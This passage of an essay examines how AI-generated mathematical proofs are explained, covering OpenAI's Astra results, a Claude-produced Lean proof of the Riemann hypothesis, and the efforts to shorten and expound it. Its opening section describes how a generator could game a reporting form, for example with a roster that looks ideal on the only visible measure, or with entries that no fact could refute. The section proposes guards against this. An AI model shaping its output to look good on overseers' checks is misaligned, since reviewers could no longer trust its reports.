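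A list of required items leads authors to report more facts, but they still write the conclusion in their own words, and busy readers may read little else. CONSORT calls for a balanced interpretation, but most authors probably believe theirs is already balanced. A hospital that put its form below the generator's usual paragraph about everyone's rest could expect much the same result.

### What a completed form can still hide

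A completed field can still be uninformative. "Normal staffing conditions apply" fills the assumptions field without mentioning illness, and "minor technical adjustments" could describe a missing condition in a theorem. A workable rule is to reject any entry that no fact could show to be false. "Each doctor can work the assigned nights" passes this test because one doctor calling in sick would refute it. A number or an example roster also passes, and a program can often check it.

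If the generator's prompt includes the form, the generator can also produce an artifact that looks good on it. For example, if the only measure in the "free choices" field is the number of nights per doctor, the roster C A C B C A C B A B A B looks ideal, although A and B alone cover the last five nights. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a few measures out of the prompt and computing them afterward.

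Some important facts will have no field. For example, the designer of a roster form is unlikely to think of C's return from sick leave. An open field for other important facts would let the generator mention it, but would also bring back free prose. A strict length limit and the one-way rule would contain most of the damage.

Another partial remedy comes from trial registration in medicine, where researchers publicly name their main outcome before they have results. A manager could likewise write down what matters, such as even shares and long breaks, before the generator starts. The generator would then not choose which measures appear on the form. The list could still be incomplete, but nobody would have tailored it to the 6-5-1 roster.

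Readers may skip the form or treat it as a seal of approval. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified form can make reviewers more confident even when the facts behind it are wrong. They recommend measuring how often reviewers approve unsafe actions instead of how much they trust the system. Their experiments had no human participants, and Venturim and colleagues tested only whether LeanTrail's labels were right, so neither study shows what readers learn from a completed form.

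The roster's form could require the manager to choose between two rosters as well as sign. It could show the 6-5-1 and 4-4-4 rosters side by side, in random order, without identifying the one the generator delivered.

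## Who explains AI-written proofs today, and how well?

Two releases in 2026 show who explains machine-checked proofs in practice. OpenAI published ten mathematical results on August 1, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Nothing suggests that either company meant to mislead, so these cases show how explanation goes when everyone involved wants it to succeed, but not how well a way of explaining proofs resists a hostile generator.

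### OpenAI's ten results

A version of OpenAI's model Astra generated these results and helped explain them. In each narration of its own thinking, according to OpenAI, the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", so the narrations are not records of the search. The reasoning traces behind them are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

Henry Yuen was about as well prepared as any reader could be for one of the results, which concerns games where two players who share quantum entanglement answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. If the players cannot always win one game, their chance of winning many games played at once should shrink quickly. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at a polynomial rate, which is fairly slow. Astra started from his paper and proved the exponential rate he had left open.

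In comments that thezvi quotes, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but was disappointed by the explanation. The manuscript spends many words on routine setup, but introduces what Yuen considers the crux, a transformation that aligns the quantum states, deep in the paper and as if it were obvious. The narration was "interesting but opaque" and left the decisive leap unexplained. Yuen thought an afternoon might be enough to check the calculations, but still could not see why anyone would have tried this approach. Yuen also questioned ChatGPT for an hour, but it answered in a frustrating mix of jargon from several fields.

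Yuen reported no false sentences but criticized the emphasis, remarking that a paper written this way would normally make readers suspect that its authors were hiding something. The logician Elliot Glazer suggested a more innocent cause, that Astra and OpenAI's earlier model Sol are bad at identifying which parts of a proof are hard when they explain it to people. Yuen's criticism is only one expert's reaction to one of the ten manuscripts, but a newcomer to the field would probably have missed the problem and taken the long setup for the important part.

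Other mathematicians mostly added to OpenAI's results, and none of the responses described here identified an error. Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Alpöge thought Claude's argument was essentially the same as OpenAI's for Ehrhart's volume conjecture but different for the other four. Alpöge also worked out which shapes reach the maximum volume in Ehrhart's conjecture (the equality case).

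Outsiders can also shorten an argument once they understand it. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had summarized it in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers by other researchers that followed from its model's May disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. Follow-up papers are better evidence of understanding than praise is, although people can sometimes build on a theorem without following its proof.

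### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. It is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

In a four-page note, Alpöge described choosing the approach and then falling far behind Claude. Alpöge did not yet understand the whole argument and released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Only one file contained comments, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* from ITHome.

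Checking the proof took about a day. On the day of release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *RH Lean proof* that all the files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written kernels accepted it. One of those programs also confirmed that the five main theorems matched a separate file of trusted statements. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its library Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof.

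The formal statement was unusually reliable because Mathlib already contained an expert-reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Astra wrote the Lean statements for OpenAI's ten results itself, so anyone relying on those has more to check.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, which runs on the same family of models as the generator. This hardly weakens their results, because the verdicts came from the kernels and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

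### A joke about 250,000 pages

Alpöge's note includes a footnote about an attempt to produce the proof as an ordinary document, which had "hit 250,000+ pages". According to Techno-Science (2026), Alpöge wrote on X on November 23 that this was a joke and apologized for the reactions it caused.

By then, The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* had reported the number as fact. ITHome used it in a calculation even after the retraction, reasoning that if 14.7 million lines of code correspond to 250,000 pages, a new version of 76,000 lines corresponds to fewer than 1,300. Two expositions of the proof later came out at 1,155 and 1,687 pages, fairly close to ITHome's estimate, even though the estimate was based on a joke.

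Because the page count was commentary, no kernel could have caught the joke. Readers learned that it was false only because Alpöge told them.

Commentary can also understate what people have checked. Several days after the release, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the Lean statement was the real Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland's page and the joint declaration had already covered that point.

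### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. They could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable one has about 300,000, plus documentation and navigation guides.

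Sernau outlined the method for ITHome's readers. The team expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplified it across the boundaries between the old files, and repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Lean made this drastic rewriting safe, because nobody had to follow every change to know that the result still proved the same five theorems. By November 26 Rubinstein had confirmed this for the compact version with six kernels.

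The shorter versions also corrected the impression the joke had left by showing that most of the original length was a choice, or at least an accident of how Alpöge and Claude had searched. Alpöge had expected this and wrote that the original code was "full of garbage".

Claude wrote all the code and documentation in the new versions, with directions and suggestions from people. According to the project's own description, no mathematician had read the whole proof and no paper accompanied it. The readable version is therefore still the generator's explanation of its own work, though a far more usable one.

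### How far the explanations have got

An illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. Arithmetic supplies an upper bound. Take certain sums over prime numbers, subtract their expected size, and combine them suitably. For any small ε, the result never exceeds *x*<sup>1/2+9ε</sup> anywhere between *Y* and *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
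2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would contradict this bound, so there are none.
3. A known symmetry pairs each zero to the left of the line with one to the right. There are none on the left either, so all of them lie on the line.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report from December 1, describes one of the central ideas of the first part, which is the hard one, as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2<sup>100</sup> cannot be smaller than 2<sup>100</sup>. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and these two constraints together lead to the bound.

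Naskręcki's guide distinguishes the parts of the argument that software has checked separately from those that the guide's makers have only read in the source code. They checked the second and third parts separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. This distinction is useful because the reader can see where the guide's description depends on somebody's interpretation of the code.

Rubinstein's exposition is the most ambitious attempt by an outsider to write the argument in the style of classical number theory. A 164-page first version appeared the day after the release, and a 265-page second version appeared a day later. The second was still the latest on Rubinstein's page after the November 26 checks. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which plays the role of the bound in the first part, and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published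 theorems but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of them proved outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written.

In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) built on Rubinstein's work and Sernau's simplification to give a much shorter derivation. It too leaves an essential arithmetic bound unproved.

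| Account | Who wrote it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Four-page note | Alpöge, partly paraphrasing Claude | Most of the argument |
| Documentation of the readable Lean version | Claude, directed by people at Anthropic | A complete reading by a mathematician |
| 265-page exposition | Rubinstein, with Claude, Codex and Gemini | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| 1,155-page exposition | Naskręcki, with substantial help from AI | A complete independent review |
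| Short derivation | Holtz | An arithmetic bound |

Within two weeks, mathematicians had readable accounts of how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but the proof of the estimate was still mostly in Lean, or in very long documents that nobody had fully reviewed.

Rubinstein is independent of Anthropic and decides what the exposition emphasizes, but the tools are only partly independent: Codex comes from OpenAI and Gemini from Google, while Claude belongs to the same family as the generator. This overlap matters more for the exposition than it did for the checks, because if Claude misread a definition and the mistake entered one of the thirteen hypotheses, the Lean proof would still pass but the exposition would be wrong. Someone could guard against this by writing each hypothesis in Lean and deriving it from the existing proof, so that the kernel could check a good part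 of the explanation.

Alpöge's note includes a timeline that Claude compiled of how the ideas arose. An outside explainer cannot recover this history from the code. Alpöge warns that some of the timeline paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". This is a sensible way to present a generator's account of itself, because readers get the history and know to give it little weight.

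### Is a checked proof enough?

For about a year and a half before the release, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison would not count an unreadable proof as a proof for his own purposes. Leo de Moura, Lean's developer, would consider it a major achievement if people checked the statement and several kernels accepted the proof. Researchers could then study it piece by piece.

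Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a proof. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia points out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and for those a reliable verdict is enough. But hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, so the verdict was not much of a surprise. James Maynard of Oxford said "We really wanted to know why it was true," and regretted the missing explanation even though he was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct.

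In the interviews, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished between proofs that people can't understand because they are badly explained and proofs that are too complicated to read in a lifetime. Many mathematicians would work on understanding the first kind, with help from AI. The second kind would make them more confident of the theorem but otherwise change little about their work. The original code was cut by more than 99% in five days, which strongly suggests that it was largely of the first kind. It is not yet known whether the remaining 76,000 lines contain ideas that people can absorb.

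Opinions also differed on whether Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal wanted an intelligible account first. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release and wrote that "the work on RH can begin". The early release let Rubinstein, Naskręcki and Holtz start on explanations within days, independently of the company that produced the proof. But it also meant that, at first, readers had almost nothing about the argument except four pages by its author.

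*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) objects to the general practice of ending a formalization once the code verifies the statement, rather than to any one release. It holds that mathematics will be better off with formalization that distills every argument until people and machines can read it equally well. Alpöge's original code plainly stopped at verification, and the readable version is a step towards what the paper recommends.

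Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes AI will eventually explain proofs better than people do. Yuen's hour with ChatGPT suggests that this had not happened by August, at least for an expert who wanted to know where an idea came from. According to Superinteressante, Terence Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof, such as which approaches failed and which steps matter, its "penumbra". A mathematician who has struggled with a problem for years usually conveys some of this knowledge without trying.

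Tao also warned in the interviews that a solution may never lead to a clear explanation. Decades ago, computers worked through an enormous number of cases to help prove that four colors are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof.
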